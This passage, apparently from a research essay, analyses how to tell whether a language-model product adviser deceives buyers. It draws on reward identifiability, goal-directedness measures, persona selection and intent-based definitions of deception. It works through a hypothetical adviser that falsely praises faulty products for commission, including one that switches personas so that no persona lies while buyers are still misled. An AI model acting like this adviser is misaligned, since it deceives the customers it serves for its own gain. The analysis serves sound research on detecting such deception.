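Armstrong and Mindermann describe an agent by a reward R and a *planner* p, which turns the reward into behaviour and includes the agent's skill, biases and mistakes. An observer sees only the resulting behaviour, p(R), and not R or p separately. Even perfect knowledge of what the agent would do in every situation doesn't narrow down R, because for any reward there is a planner that produces the observed behaviour. One such planner ignores the reward and always outputs that behaviour.

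Such a planner looks like a cheat, and one might hope to exclude it by preferring the simplest explanation. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that generates the planner and the reward. They then construct three explanations that are almost as short as any could be. For the product adviser, they would look like this, if we count whatever settles the adviser's random choices as part of its situation:

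| Planner | Reward |
|---|---|
| Sends the observed messages whatever the reward is | 0 for everything |
| Picks the message with the highest immediate reward | 1 for the message the adviser in fact sends, 0 for the other |
| Picks the message with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for the message the adviser in fact sends, 0 for the other |

Each explanation adds only a few lines of code to a description of the behaviour. No explanation can be much shorter than that description, since running the planner on the reward reproduces the behaviour. The explanation that people would accept as correct is probably longer, because it has to specify where the agent goes wrong and by how much. Armstrong and Mindermann call this last claim a conjecture and support it with examples of human bias. Their results also depend on using a reasonable programming language, since one could contrive a language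 in which any chosen explanation is short.

Preferring the simplest explanation doesn't distinguish a reward from its opposite either. If we reverse the sign of the reward and have the planner minimise it instead of maximising it, the behaviour stays the same and the program is barely longer.

Opposite payoffs can fit the same behaviour even when both planners are more plausible than an adviser that always chooses what it likes least. In Armstrong and Mindermann's poker example, Alice holds two kings, and the shared cards include a king and two tens, so her opponent Bob can beat her only if he holds the other two tens. Bob has been betting confidently, and Alice calls. She may want to win the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her. Or she may want to lose in order to flatter Bob, and be taking his confidence as a sign that he has the tens.

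### Two advisers with the same record

Opposite payoffs can also explain the same messages from the product adviser. Suppose one adviser works for commission, recognises every fault and lies about 60% of them. Another wants whatever is best for the buyer but recognises only 40% of faults, and sincerely calls the other faulty products "good". Both praise every good product and 60% of the faulty ones. Neither is a perfect planner, since the first passes up 40% of its profitable lies and the second overlooks most faults.

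Buyers have no reason to treat the two advisers differently, but under Skyrms's definition only the commission-seeker is deceptive, because only it gains from the false message "good". Sobel's definition of a lie also distinguishes them, but by their beliefs rather than their payoffs.

An experimenter could tell them apart by changing the situation:

| Change | Commission-seeker | Buyer-serving adviser |
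|---|---|---|
| Make every fault impossible to miss | Still praises 60% of faulty products | Praises none of them |
| Ask which products are faulty, with no customer present and nothing at stake | Identifies all the faulty products | Identifies 40% of them |
| Pay the adviser when a customer leaves without buying, instead of for a sale | Starts calling good products "faulty" | Gives the same advice as before |

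The first change is the easiest to make with a language model. If the prompt includes a plain statement that the product failed its inspection, it's hard to believe that the model misses 60% of the faults. If the fault appears only within pages of measurements, the model could more plausibly overlook it, and the experimenter can add a plain statement of the fault and see whether the false praise disappears. The separate recognition test is less direct, because a model might spot a fault when asked about it but overlook it while writing advice for a customer.

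Changing the commission separates the advisers only if we assume that it doesn't affect how well they recognise faults. A buyer-serving adviser might inspect products less carefully when the commission is high, like someone who would rather not find faults. Its false praise would then rise with the commission, just as the commission-seeker's would.

Armstrong and Mindermann call such assumptions *normative*. They concern the reward or the planner, and the observer can't deduce them from behaviour alone. Without any, more experiments wouldn't help, because some planner would make the favoured reward fit whatever results they produced. People often agree about what others want and where they go wrong, so Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people share assumptions they didn't learn from observation. For the adviser, useful assumptions would be that it chooses messages with higher payoffs more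 often than messages with lower ones, and that its payoffs depend on purchases rather than on the messages themselves.

Looking at how the decision is made could also help. Armstrong and Mindermann write two short programs for Alice. One estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above a half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below a half. A reader could tell from the programs which Alice wants the money, provided that the quantity labelled as her chance of winning really represents it, but the numbers inside a language model have no such labels.

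### When the verdict survives

An adviser may care about both the sale and the buyer. Suppose it gives the sale a weight of w and the buyer's payoff a weight of 1 − w, where w is between 0 and 1. When a buyer takes home a faulty product, the adviser's payoff is

$$w \cdot 1 + (1-w)\cdot(-1) = 2w - 1$$

If the buyer had known about the fault and walked away, the adviser would have got 0. The false "good" therefore benefits the adviser exactly when w exceeds 1/2. The gain rises from 0.2 at w = 0.6 to 0.8 at w = 0.9, but Skyrms's definition gives the same verdict in both cases.

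The value of w inferred from the 60% rate of false praise depends on the planner. The table assumes that customers buy after "good" and not after "faulty", and that the adviser expects this.

| Assumption about the adviser | Implied w | Is the false "good" deceptive under Skyrms's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| It recognises every fault and always sends a message that is best for it | Exactly 1/2, since it must be indifferent to use both messages | No |
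| It recognises every fault and follows the logit model | Above 1/2 | Yes |
| It recognises 40% of faults and always sends a message that seems best for it | At most 1/2 | No |

In the logit case, λ(2w − 1) must equal log(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41, where λ measures how sharply the adviser responds to payoffs. If λ is 1, w is about 0.70, and if λ is 4, w is about 0.55. The verdict doesn't depend on λ, but the adviser's treatment of good products helps narrow λ down. Selling a good product is worth 1 to the adviser whatever w is, so the logit model predicts that the adviser will praise 73% of good products if λ is 1 and 98% if λ is 4. Since the adviser praises all of them, λ must be very large and w only just above 1/2.

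Choices in other situations can put bounds on w without such a precise model. Suppose the prompt says that the customer will follow the adviser's recommendation, and the experimenter varies L, the customer's loss from a faulty product. The adviser then gains by misleading the customer if w exceeds L/(1 + L). If the adviser recognises every fault, usually misleads customers when L is 1.5 and usually tells them the truth when L is 3, w lies between 0.6 and 0.75. The original buyer loses 1, which puts the threshold at 0.5, so the adviser gains by misleading that buyer at any w in this range. If the experimenter had tried only losses of 1/3 and 3 and seen the same pattern, w could lie anywhere between 0.25 and 0.75, and the verdict would be undecided.

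In *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) call a reward *partially identifiable* if the data rule out some candidates but leave more than one, which can happen even with unlimited data. They point out that this ambiguity does no harm if all the remaining candidates give the same answer to the question we want to settle. So narrowing w to the range from 0.6 to 0.75 is enough for Skyrms's definition, but we would need more data to find the size of the adviser's gain.

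When the question is how large a quantity is, Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the answer with the smallest worst-case error. They treat each piece of evidence as a constraint on the reward and call the rewards that satisfy all the constraints the *feasible set*. If w is between 0.6 and 0.75, the gain from the false "good" is between 0.2 and 0.5, so the safest estimate is 0.35, which is wrong by at most 0.15. With the wider range, the gain is between −0.5 and 0.5, so the safest estimate is 0, which could be wrong by as much as 0.5.

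All these bounds depend on having the right model of how payoffs produce choices. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, studied what happens when that model is slightly wrong. A wrong value of λ does no serious harm in the standard models, because the inferred reward still ranks strategies in the right order. But a slight error in the effects of actions or in the discount rate, which sets how much less later rewards count, can give a reward almost unrelated to the true one. Small errors in the observed behaviour can also reverse the inferred preferences. For example, the logit model assigns opposite preferences to an adviser that misleads 51% of the time and one that misleads 49% of the time, even though they behave almost identically.

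These are worst-case results over very large sets of possible rewards, and Skalse and Abate suggest that narrowing the set may avoid some of them. The product adviser's case is much simpler because a single sale involves no discounting. After a thousand conversations about faulty products, the standard error on a rate of 60% would be about 1.5 percentage points, so sampling error is unlikely to hide a true rate below 50%. But describing the adviser by w alone narrows the set by assuming that its payoffs depend only on sales and buyers' interests. If it just tends to use upbeat language, no value of w describes its payoffs.

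### Rewards recovered from language models

In *Learning from Failures*, Patel, Bou and colleagues (2025) tried to recover a known reward from language models. They first trained models to produce less toxic text, using a publicly available toxicity classifier to supply the reward. They then paired outputs from the original and trained models and looked for a reward that scored the trained models' outputs higher.

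Their candidate rewards are weighted sums of the numbers a language model uses to represent a text. Each pair of texts rules out the weights that would rank it wrongly, but many sets of weights remain. The researchers therefore give extra attention to "failures", the pairs that the current reward ranks wrongly or only just gets right, and require a wider gap between the two scores. They report that training with the recovered reward lowered toxicity almost as much as training with the true reward.

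Patel and colleagues also prove that the wider gap shrinks the feasible set, but this rules out ties and small numbers, not rival rankings. Multiplying every reward by 10 makes every gap ten times wider without changing any ranking, so a reward that already ranks the failures correctly can be scaled up to meet the stricter requirement. Any improvement in accuracy therefore has to come from other parts of the method, such as the penalty on large weights or the extra training on difficult pairs.

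The method also assumes that the trained model's output is the better one in each pair. This is one of the assumptions about the planner that Armstrong and Mindermann say an observer must make. The assumption may be false for some pairs, because sampling can produce a bad output from a well-trained model. The recovered reward, like the training reward, scores texts, so it wouldn't show what a sale is worth to the adviser.

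### Prediction without a unique payoff

Perhaps we don't need to find the one true payoff function, only one that predicts a model's choices well. The utilities fitted to language models' forced choices did predict new choices well. *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) develops a measure from this idea, which comes from the philosopher Daniel Dennett. On this measure, a decision is more goal-directed towards a utility function the better we can predict it by assuming that it optimises that function.

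To apply the measure, we need to know what a system pursuing the goal would do. MacDermott and colleagues don't assume that it would act perfectly. For each level of success it could achieve, they take the most random strategy that achieves it, so that the prediction assumes as little as possible beyond the goal. For a single choice, these strategies have the logit form, with one strategy for each value of λ. If σ is the observed strategy, σ_λ is the predicted one and k is the number of options, the score for a utility function U is

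$$\text{MEG}_U(\sigma) = \max_{\lambda}\; \mathbb{E}_{\sigma}\!\left[\log \sigma_\lambda(m \mid \theta) - \log \frac{1}{k}\right]$$

*Maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG) measures how much better a prediction does than random guessing. Each is scored by the average logarithm of the probability it gave to the actual choice, and MEG is the difference between the two scores. In the paper's example, a mouse can turn left or right and goes towards the cheese 80% of the time. The best prediction gives that turn a probability of 0.8, for an average logarithm of −0.50. Random guessing averages −0.69, so the mouse's MEG is 0.19. A mouse that always found the cheese would have a MEG of 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options.

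The same formula gives the following scores for the product adviser. The columns differ only in what we take the adviser to observe.

| Utility function | Adviser observes the product's true condition | Adviser misses 60% of faults |
|---|---|---|
| A sale is worth 1 | 0.19 | 0.19 |
| The buyer's payoff | 0.08 | 0.69 |

If the adviser sees every fault, sales predict its messages better than the buyer's interests do. If it misses 60% of faults, the buyer's interests predict the same messages perfectly, because it praises exactly the products that look good to it. We therefore can't use the measure to distinguish the commission-seeker from the mistaken adviser, since we have to determine which faults the adviser recognises before calculating the score.

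A high score doesn't show that the system is trying to bring about the outcome either. MacDermott and colleagues point out that avoiding a goal can score as highly as pursuing it, so an adviser that drove away 80% of its customers would also score 0.19 for sales. They suggest fixing this by giving such cases a negative score.

Some behaviour fits the wrong goal best, and this problem is harder to fix. In one experiment, the researchers calculated optimal strategies for crossing a small grid to a goal region of one to four squares. As the region grew, the strategies' scores for the true goal fell, because reaching it required less precision. When the researchers searched for the best-fitting utility function instead, the score stayed high. The strategies headed for the nearest goal squares, so they also fitted a narrower goal that gave high rewards only to those squares.

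The choice of outcome also matters. If the outcomes are a strategy's own actions and the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic strategy gets the maximum score. MacDermott and colleagues therefore say that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards its own text wouldn't be very insightful. For the adviser, the outcomes should be purchases, and the experimenter would have to be able to vary the advice and see how customers respond.

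Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, not an objective property of the system. One of their objections is that goals can be described at different levels of detail. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese or an end to its hunger. Likewise, the adviser's goal might be the sale, the commission or the buyer's pleasure when paying. If these always occur together, no record of its advice can show which one is the goal.

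They also object that the measure treats a single agent in isolation. In one of their examples, two mice compete for the cheese, and one sees the other move away from it. To decide what to do, the watching mouse needs to know whether its rival is bluffing or just has a poor sense of smell. A buyer who hears "good" has the same problem with the two advisers.

The two columns of the adviser's scores support Rajcic and Søgaard's point that the result depends on the model. An experimenter can still find evidence for one model over another by testing whether the adviser recognises faults. Rajcic and Søgaard describe a method, due to Everitt and colleagues, that first measures a system's capabilities and then compares its behaviour with the best those capabilities allow. If a separate test showed that the adviser misses 60% of faults, we would have a reason to use the second column.

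Predictive success is enough for a buyer who only wants to know how often "good" means good. Skyrms's definition also depends on whether the adviser gained, and two payoff functions that fit the existing record equally well can imply different answers. Their predictions may also differ for a new commission or clearer inspection reports.

Even if we know how well the adviser recognises faults, MacDermott and colleagues' measure applies only to the range of situations in which someone observed its behaviour. The system prompt about never losing a sale raised the rate of false praise to 90%. Under that prompt, an adviser that recognises every fault scores 0.49 for sales and 0.005 for the buyer's payoff. Under the prompt about candid advice, which lowered the rate to 10%, the two scores are swapped.

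## If behaviour changes with persona and prompt, who is the sender and what is its strategy?

An adviser that tries to make sales under one system prompt and to serve buyers' interests under another could be one sender with a complicated strategy or two senders with simple ones. Game theory doesn't settle which description is right, because it starts from a given list of players. The question rarely comes up for a human seller, since the same person talks to customers, remembers them and collects the commission. For a language model, at least four things could be the sender.

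| Candidate | What it consists of | Where it is present |
|---|---|---|
| The trained weights | The internal numbers that training produced | Every conversation, in every shop that uses the model |
| The model with one system prompt | The weights, the shop's prompt and the rule for selecting tokens | Every conversation in this shop |
| The default Assistant | The character that post-training refined | Most conversations, unless the prompt or the dialogue displaces it |
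| The character being played | A pushy seller, for example | One conversation, or part of one |

The weights are the easiest to identify, but they make an odd player. There is no product, buyer or message until someone supplies a prompt, and a strategy for the weights would have to cover every possible text. Shanahan distinguishes this bare model from the dialogue system that a developer builds around it. He denies that the bare model has beliefs. He thinks it at least makes sense to ask whether the whole system has them, although he answers no for a simple chatbot. The model with one system prompt is close to Shanahan's whole system, and it is what the shop's customers deal with.

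### Role play

In *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) propose describing a dialogue system as playing a character outlined in its prompt. They compare the model to an improviser who keeps many possible characters in play, with a probability for each, and narrows them down as the conversation goes on, rather than to an actor whose script settles the character in advance.

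They illustrate this with the game of 20 questions. A person who agrees to think of an object picks one and sticks to it. A language model may only give answers that are consistent with its earlier ones. If the player gives up and asks what the object was, the model names something that fits. If the player regenerates that reply, the model may name a different object that also fits, which couldn't happen if it had chosen one at the start.

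Similarly, before the product adviser's first reply, there may be no fact about whether the buyer is talking to a candid adviser or a pushy seller. Once it has praised a faulty product, the conversation fits the seller better, so its later replies will tend to be pushy too. Shanahan and colleagues mention an exception, in which a system commits itself by recording the object in a hidden monologue. Likewise, an adviser whose hidden working includes a plan to push the sale has taken on the seller's role before the buyer reads anything.

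On this account, only characters have anything like payoffs. The seller wants the sale in the sense that Iago wants Othello's ruin, but the model that generates the seller has no preferences or goals of its own, "not even simulated versions". Any numbers in the adviser's payoff column would therefore have to come from the character.

Shanahan and colleagues were writing mainly about models that had not yet been trained with reinforcement learning, so their claim that nothing lies behind the character needs separate support for current chatbots. They also concede that once role play has real effects, for example through email, the difference between playing an agent that acts for itself and being one starts to look moot.

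### Persona selection

The persona selection model extends this picture to post-training. According to Marks and colleagues, pre-training teaches a model a distribution over personas, and post-training acts as evidence about which of them the Assistant is. Each training example gives more weight to the personas that would have produced the desired reply. After post-training the model still has a distribution over personas, and the text of a conversation shifts it further. Marks and colleagues don't claim that the Assistant is one coherent persona across all contexts.

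We can write this as a strategy for the signalling game. Let k label the personas, and let c again be everything in the prompt apart from the state. Then

$$\sigma(m \mid \theta, c) = \sum_k P(k \mid \theta, c)\,\sigma_k(m \mid \theta, c)$$

Here σ_k is the strategy of persona k, and P(k | θ, c) is the weight the model gives that persona. A sentence in the prompt about never losing a sale could raise the adviser's rate of false praise from 0.6 to 0.9 by giving the seller persona more weight, without changing any persona's strategy.

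Marks and colleagues think it is reasonable to attribute beliefs and goals to the Assistant, as one would to a character in a story, but much less clear that one can attribute them to the model. They are unsure whether the Assistant's goals explain everything the system does, and they describe several views of what else might be involved, each of which suggests attributing the payoffs to something different.

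| View | What lies behind the Assistant | Whose payoffs could explain a misleading reply |
|---|---|---|
| Operating system | A simulator with no goals | The character's |
| Router | A simple mechanism that chooses which persona to use | Perhaps nobody's, although training may have rewarded the choice |
| Actor | Another human-like persona, which plays the Assistant | The actor's, if it distorts the part for its own ends |
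| Shoggoth, named after an alien creature from horror fiction | A model with alien goals of its own | The model's |

The router, a mechanism that switches the model between personas, is the most awkward case for definitions of deception. In an example from Marks and colleagues, a developer trains a model to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing what happened at the 2024 Olympics. The model can play Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, or Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. It could learn to play an Alice who lies about the Olympics, or it could switch to Bob, who sincerely denies knowing, whenever the subject comes up.

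The product adviser could do the same by switching from an expert to a novice whenever a product has failed its inspection. If the novice can't read inspection reports, it sincerely calls the product "good". The buyer ends up with the same false belief as before, so the message is deceptive by Sobel's formula, even though neither persona lies or has to want a sale. The buyer is misled because the persona's weight, P(k | θ, c), depends on the state. Questioning the two personas separately would reveal nothing wrong with either.

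Marks and colleagues report one experiment that suggests a model's preferences can affect what it writes outside the Assistant's turns. They gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 an unfinished user message to continue, in which the user was flipping a coin to choose between two tasks. Heads meant a probability problem about dice, and tails meant a script for poisoning a city's water supply. The model wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. A similar bias appeared across 50 variants, while the pre-trained version of the model usually gave the two results about equal probability.

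This result fits more than one of the views. The model itself may have acquired the preference, it may have learned to predict events that go the way the Assistant would like, or the Assistant's traits may carry over into the other voices the model produces. Marks and colleagues also observe that, outside conversations, trained models mostly produce the same kind of text as pre-trained ones, which is evidence against a hidden agent that pursues its goals everywhere.

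### Which prompts are the same situation?

Whichever candidate we choose as the sender, we still have to specify its strategy. In game theory, a strategy specifies what a player does at each *information set*, a group of situations that the player can't tell apart. An adviser who learns only whether a product is good or faulty has two information sets, so the probability of saying "good" at each one describes the adviser's whole strategy.

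A language model can respond to any difference in its input. Under a literal reading of "information set", "the product failed its inspection" and "inspection result: failed" put the model in two different information sets, and so does each spelling mistake a customer makes. Two descriptions of a game count as the same situation only if an analyst treats them that way. This choice can matter a great deal, because a model such as GPT-4o-mini may bluff far more under one description than under another.

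An analyst who keeps every prompt separate gets a strategy for each one, but this won't show what the model does when the next customer words a question differently. An analyst who pools prompts has to decide how much weight each one gets:

$$\bar\sigma(m \mid \theta) = \sum_c P(c \mid \theta)\,\sigma(m \mid \theta, c)$$

Suppose an experimenter runs the pushy and candid system prompts equally often. Their rates of false praise are 90% and 10% respectively, so the average is 50%, and a product called "good" has a 0.67 probability of being good. If 95% of actual customers encounter the pushy prompt, the average rate is 86% and the probability is only 0.54. Both calculations are correct, but customers should rely on the second because it uses the mix of prompts they actually encounter.

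A natural way to compute the buyer's posteriors is to pool the prompts that the buyer can't tell apart, weighting each by how often buyers encounter it. Bayes' rule describes what the buyer can learn, so the buyer's information determines which conversations to pool, whoever we decide the sender is. This pooling rule doesn't determine whose payoffs count.

### Two personas behind one rate

The adviser's 60% rate of false praise could come from two personas. The model might play a candid adviser, who reports every product correctly, in 40% of conversations, and a seller, who calls everything "good", in the other 60%. Good products would then always receive praise, and faulty ones would receive it 60% of the time, as in the original example.

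| What the buyer knows about the persona | Probability that a product called "good" is good | Is a false "good" deceptive by Sobel's definition? |
|---|---|---|
| Only how common each persona is | 0.625 | Yes |
| It is the seller | 0.5 | No, if the buyer would also ignore "faulty" |
| It is the candid adviser | 1 | The case never arises |

All the false praise comes from the seller, and buyers who recognised the seller could ignore what it said. The false praise misleads them because some of the praise they hear comes from the candid adviser, and they can't tell which of the two is speaking.

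McWhirter's definition, which compares a sender with a population of senders, fits this case well if we treat the conversations as the population. A product that the seller calls "good" has a 0.5 chance of being faulty, compared with 0.375 across all conversations, so the seller misuses the word. If we treat the whole model as one sender among other shops' advisers, and they all use the same model in the same way, none of them misuses the word.

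Each persona's overall share isn't always enough to calculate the posterior. Suppose the seller still appears in 60% of conversations, but in 90% of those about faulty products and 30% of those about good ones. Faulty products are then called "good" 90% of the time, and the probability that a product called "good" is good falls from 0.625 to about 0.53.

Pooling also affects the payoffs that an observer would infer. Suppose the seller values only sales and the candid adviser values only the buyer's payoff. MacDermott and colleagues' measure of goal-directedness, where 0.69 is the maximum, then gives these scores:

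| Utility function | Seller | Candid adviser | Both together |
|---|---|---|---|
| A sale is worth 1 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.19 |
| The buyer's payoff | 0 | 0.69 | 0.08 |

Each persona's goal predicts its messages perfectly. To someone with only the combined record, the personas would look like one half-hearted seller. The logit model leads to a similar mistake because it implies that the adviser barely gains from a false "good", whereas the seller persona gains the full commission.

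Longer conversations can show whether the personas exist. If a buyer asks about two faulty products, a persona that lasts the whole conversation praises both or neither, while an adviser that chooses at random for each product often praises just one.

| Number of faulty products praised | Persona fixed for the conversation | Fresh choice for each product |
|---|---|---|
| Both | 60% | 36% |
| One | 0% | 48% |
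| Neither | 40% | 16% |

The role-play account predicts something like the middle column, because after one reply about a faulty product, only one of the two characters still fits the conversation. Whether the persona is fixed also affects what buyers should believe. If it is fixed, a buyer who hears "good" once should assign a 75% chance to talking to the seller. If they hear it about two products in a row, that chance rises to about 86%, and the probability that each product is good drops from 0.625 to 0.57. If the persona is chosen afresh each time, the probability that each product is good stays at 0.625 however often the adviser says "good".

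### Do different personas share preferences?

The seller and the candid adviser are defined to have opposite preferences. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) studied how the preferences of real personas compare in two models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B. They had each model choose between two tasks at a time from a pool of 6,000, and used Mazeika and colleagues' method to fit a utility to each task. They then trained a *linear probe*, which predicts these utilities from a weighted sum of the numbers the model computes while reading a task. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 in Gemma and 0.94 in Qwen.

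The researchers trained the probe on the default Assistant, without any persona prompt, and then had Gemma adopt other personas, including a mathematician, a strategist who wants influence and an evil character. The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.146 with the Assistant's. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's preferences, it should have predicted the evil persona's utilities slightly worse than chance, but its predictions had a correlation of +0.243 with them. Across all pairs of the seven personas, a probe trained on one persona predicted another's utilities better than the first persona's own utilities did.

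A correlation of 0.243 is weak, accounting for only about 6% of the variation. Gilg and colleagues got a much larger effect by *steering*, which means directly altering the model's internal activity. While Gemma read two tasks, they added the probe's weights to its activity for one task and subtracted them for the other. Across six personas, moving from the strongest negative setting to the strongest positive one raised the average probability of choosing the steered task from about 0.05 to 0.95. They could also make the evil persona choose a benign task, which counts against the suggestion that the probe only measures how faithfully the model follows its persona prompt.

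Gemma's personas therefore seem to share some of the mechanism that turns preferences into choices, but this doesn't mean that they share preferences. A payoff function represents the preferences, and these changed with the persona. Gilg and colleagues also looked for a common set of preferences towards which probes from different personas converged, as one might expect if a single agent were behind all the personas, but found no clear evidence of one.

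Much smaller changes to the prompt can shift preferences too. Adding a sentence such as "You adore cheese" changed the model's choices on tasks about that subject, and the probe's scores changed with them (correlation about 0.95). But adding "You are a helpful assistant" left Gemma's utilities almost the same as with no persona prompt (correlation 0.975). In an initial sample of 15 persona prompts, only the evil one produced utilities that correlated negatively with the default. So the Assistant's preferences are somewhat stable, though a prompt can override them.

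These results may not hold for other models. Steering had no comparable effect on Qwen. When Gilg and colleagues compared Qwen's default Assistant with a version trained to be a sadist, a probe from either one predicted almost nothing about the other. They suggest that a smaller model like Gemma may compress its personas' preferences into a shared format, while larger models keep them more separate.

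### What survives an opposing prompt

A tendency that came from training and persisted under every persona would be a reason to treat the weights as the sender. In *More Than Just Style*, Liu, Wang and colleagues (2026) looked for such tendencies in four models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. They trained one version of each model to favour logic and consistency ("Thinking") and another to favour empathy and personal values ("Feeling"). They then prompted the trained models to adopt the opposite personality and gave them decisions to make.

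In one task, models chose between machines with different numbers of previous observations. The table shows how often versions of Llama 3.2 3B chose the machine with fewer.

| Version | No personality prompt | Prompted to be "Thinking" |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 74.3% | 78.6% |
| Trained to be "Feeling" | 31.3% | 66.3% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that trained tendencies persist and that opposing instructions don't readily override them. In this case, the opposing prompt reduced the difference from 43 percentage points to 12.3, a drop of more than two thirds. They also report a case where the opposing prompt reversed the tendency. Training evidently has some effect that a persona prompt doesn't erase, but an observer who ignored the prompt would predict this model's choices badly.

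### How far one measurement carries over

In *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested whether a persona's effect measured with one prompt applies to others. They used 57 personal attributes and models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. They changed one attribute at a time, such as a person's tolerance for risk, and recorded how much the model's preference between two answers shifted. They then estimated, as a multiplier, how much training had strengthened or weakened each attribute's effect.

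The multipliers often helped to predict answers to new questions, but they didn't carry over well to a reworded prompt. In all six pairs of trained and untrained models, estimating them again for the reworded prompt predicted the answers better than rescaling the old ones. A simpler comparison that used only trained models gave the same result. The correlations between the old and new multipliers were 0.97 to 0.99, but mostly because of an average effect common to all the attributes. Without it, they were between 0.15 and 0.63. Other changes caused fewer problems, and measurements often remained useful when the researchers changed only the examples in the prompt.

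Gonnermann-Müller, Haase and colleagues (2026), in *Stable Personas*, seem to find the opposite. They had seven models play people with low, moderate or high levels of ADHD symptoms, and worded each persona prompt in three ways. The assigned persona explained about 90% of the variation in symptom scores, and the wording less than 1%.

The wording's share is so small partly because the personas were so different. On a questionnaire scored from 0 to 36, the low persona averaged about 1 and the high persona 29. The moderate persona averaged 15.1 with one wording and 21.1 with another. Rewording a prompt is therefore unlikely to turn an extreme character into its opposite, but it can matter for a character in the middle, such as the adviser with a 60% rate of false praise or any sender whose gain from misleading is close to zero.

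A persona can also fade during a conversation. Between the 6th and 18th turns, the models' answers to the questionnaire hardly changed, but raters who read the conversations scored the high persona 3.5 points lower and the moderate one 2.4 points lower. The raters were also language models, although their scores agreed closely with those of five psychologists on a small sample from a related experiment. If the adviser's candour faded in the same way, asking it late in a conversation whether it was still a candid adviser might not reveal the change.

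A model can also drift from its default Assistant persona. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) link this persona to a direction in the model's internal activity and describe the model's position along that direction as "somewhat fragile". Prompts can deliberately push the model away from the Assistant, but it can also drift away in ordinary conversations. Marks and colleagues add that emotional conversations are one cause of this drift, and that the same direction exists before post-training, when it seems to represent helpful human characters. An upset customer might therefore talk to a different character from the one the shop tested.

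Behaviour can vary with context even when the character stays the same. Han, Kwon and Gratch (2026), in *Personality Expression Across Contexts*, gave models identical personality prompts in four kinds of conversation. In a language model's ratings of the dialogues, high and low levels of a trait differed clearly in small talk and a joint ranking task, but less in a refund dispute and when comforting someone. Han and colleagues compare this with a theory from human psychology that treats a trait as a distribution of momentary behaviour, which varies with a person's goals and situation. An adviser that is blunt with engineers and gentle with nervous first-time buyers might likewise be following one rule that depends on the customer. In that case, the analyst should model a single sender whose strategy takes the type of customer as an input.

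### One preference system or many?

The coin-flip experiment is the best evidence for a single underlying preference system, because the model's preference against helping to poison a city appeared when it was writing someone else's words. But developers train models to refuse that kind of request, and nobody has shown that a mild preference, such as one for a sale over no sale, would also appear in other voices. The steering experiments show where preferences act on choices, but they can't show what the model itself favours, because the researchers chose the direction in which to push.

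The evidence that a model has many sets of preferences is stronger than the evidence that it has one, at least for models playing characters under instruction. A persona prompt can reverse a model's preferences, and a single sentence can shift them. But treating every wording as a new sender would go too far, because Skyrms's definition requires a sender to mislead systematically. A sender that existed for only one prompt, which might never recur, would have no pattern of behaviour to examine.

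I think it makes sense to test how far a payoff attribution extends before choosing the sender. An experimenter could measure the adviser's preferences under twenty paraphrases of the shop's system prompt, and also late in long conversations. If the adviser favours the sale throughout, we can treat the model with that prompt as one sender and say that it gains from a false "good". If some paraphrases reverse the preference, Skyrms's definition gives no single verdict on the shop's adviser, although a buyer who can't see the prompt can still calculate what the adviser's praise is worth.

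## What would it mean for a language model to intend to deceive?

An adviser who falsely tells a buyer "good" can gain from the message without having sent it in order to gain. If we know the adviser's payoffs and the prompts under which they hold, we can apply Skyrms's definition. Intentional deception also requires the effect on the buyer to be the adviser's reason for sending the message. Philosophers disagree about what it takes to have a reason, and so about whether a language model could have such a reason.

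### Would the sender still send the message?

Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues, in *Honesty Is the Best Policy*, proposed a definition that refers only to behaviour. They set it in a *structural causal game*, a diagram whose arrows run from each variable to the variables it affects. Some of the variables are matters of chance, others are the players' decisions, and the rest are payoffs. As Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023) restate it in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, a sender deceives a target about a proposition if three conditions hold:

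1. The sender intentionally causes the target's decision.
2. The target believes the proposition, and it is false.
3. The sender does not believe the proposition.

A player believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed the proposition to be true, and would have acted differently had it observed the proposition to be false. A sender intends an effect if it would do at least as well by switching to some alternative, such as honesty, were the effect certain to happen anyway.

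Sahbane and colleagues illustrate this with a war game. A signaller is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise. It knows its own strength and either defends or retreats. The target sees only that choice and wants to attack only a weak signaller. The signaller gets 2 if the target doesn't attack, plus 1 for the action that suits its type, which is defending if it is strong and retreating if it is weak. In equilibrium, the signaller always defends, and the target attacks only after a retreat. A weak signaller then has these payoffs:

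| What the target does | Signaller defends | Signaller retreats |
|---|---|---|
| Attacks only after a retreat | 2 | 1 |
| Never attacks | 2 | 3 |

The weak signaller would retreat if there were no danger of an attack, so it defends in order to prevent the attack. This is deception, because the target acts as if it had seen a strong signaller, and the weak signaller doesn't believe that it is strong. If a weak signaller got its extra 1 for defending instead, it would defend whether or not the target might attack. It then wouldn't count as intending to prevent the attack, although the target would see the same moves.

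For a single state, we can write the test as two inequalities. Suppose message m leads to response y, and the honest message n leads to response z. The sender prefers m, and intends y, if

$$U(m,y) > U(n,z) \quad\text{and}\quad U(n,y) \ge U(m,y)$$

Here U is the sender's payoff. The table applies the test to the product adviser, who has just seen a faulty product.

| What earns the adviser points | "Good", and the customer buys | "Faulty", and the customer walks away | "Faulty", but the customer buys anyway | Did it intend the sale? |
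|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for a sale | 1 | 0 | 1 | Yes |
| 1 for a cheerful reply | 1 | 0 | 0 | No |
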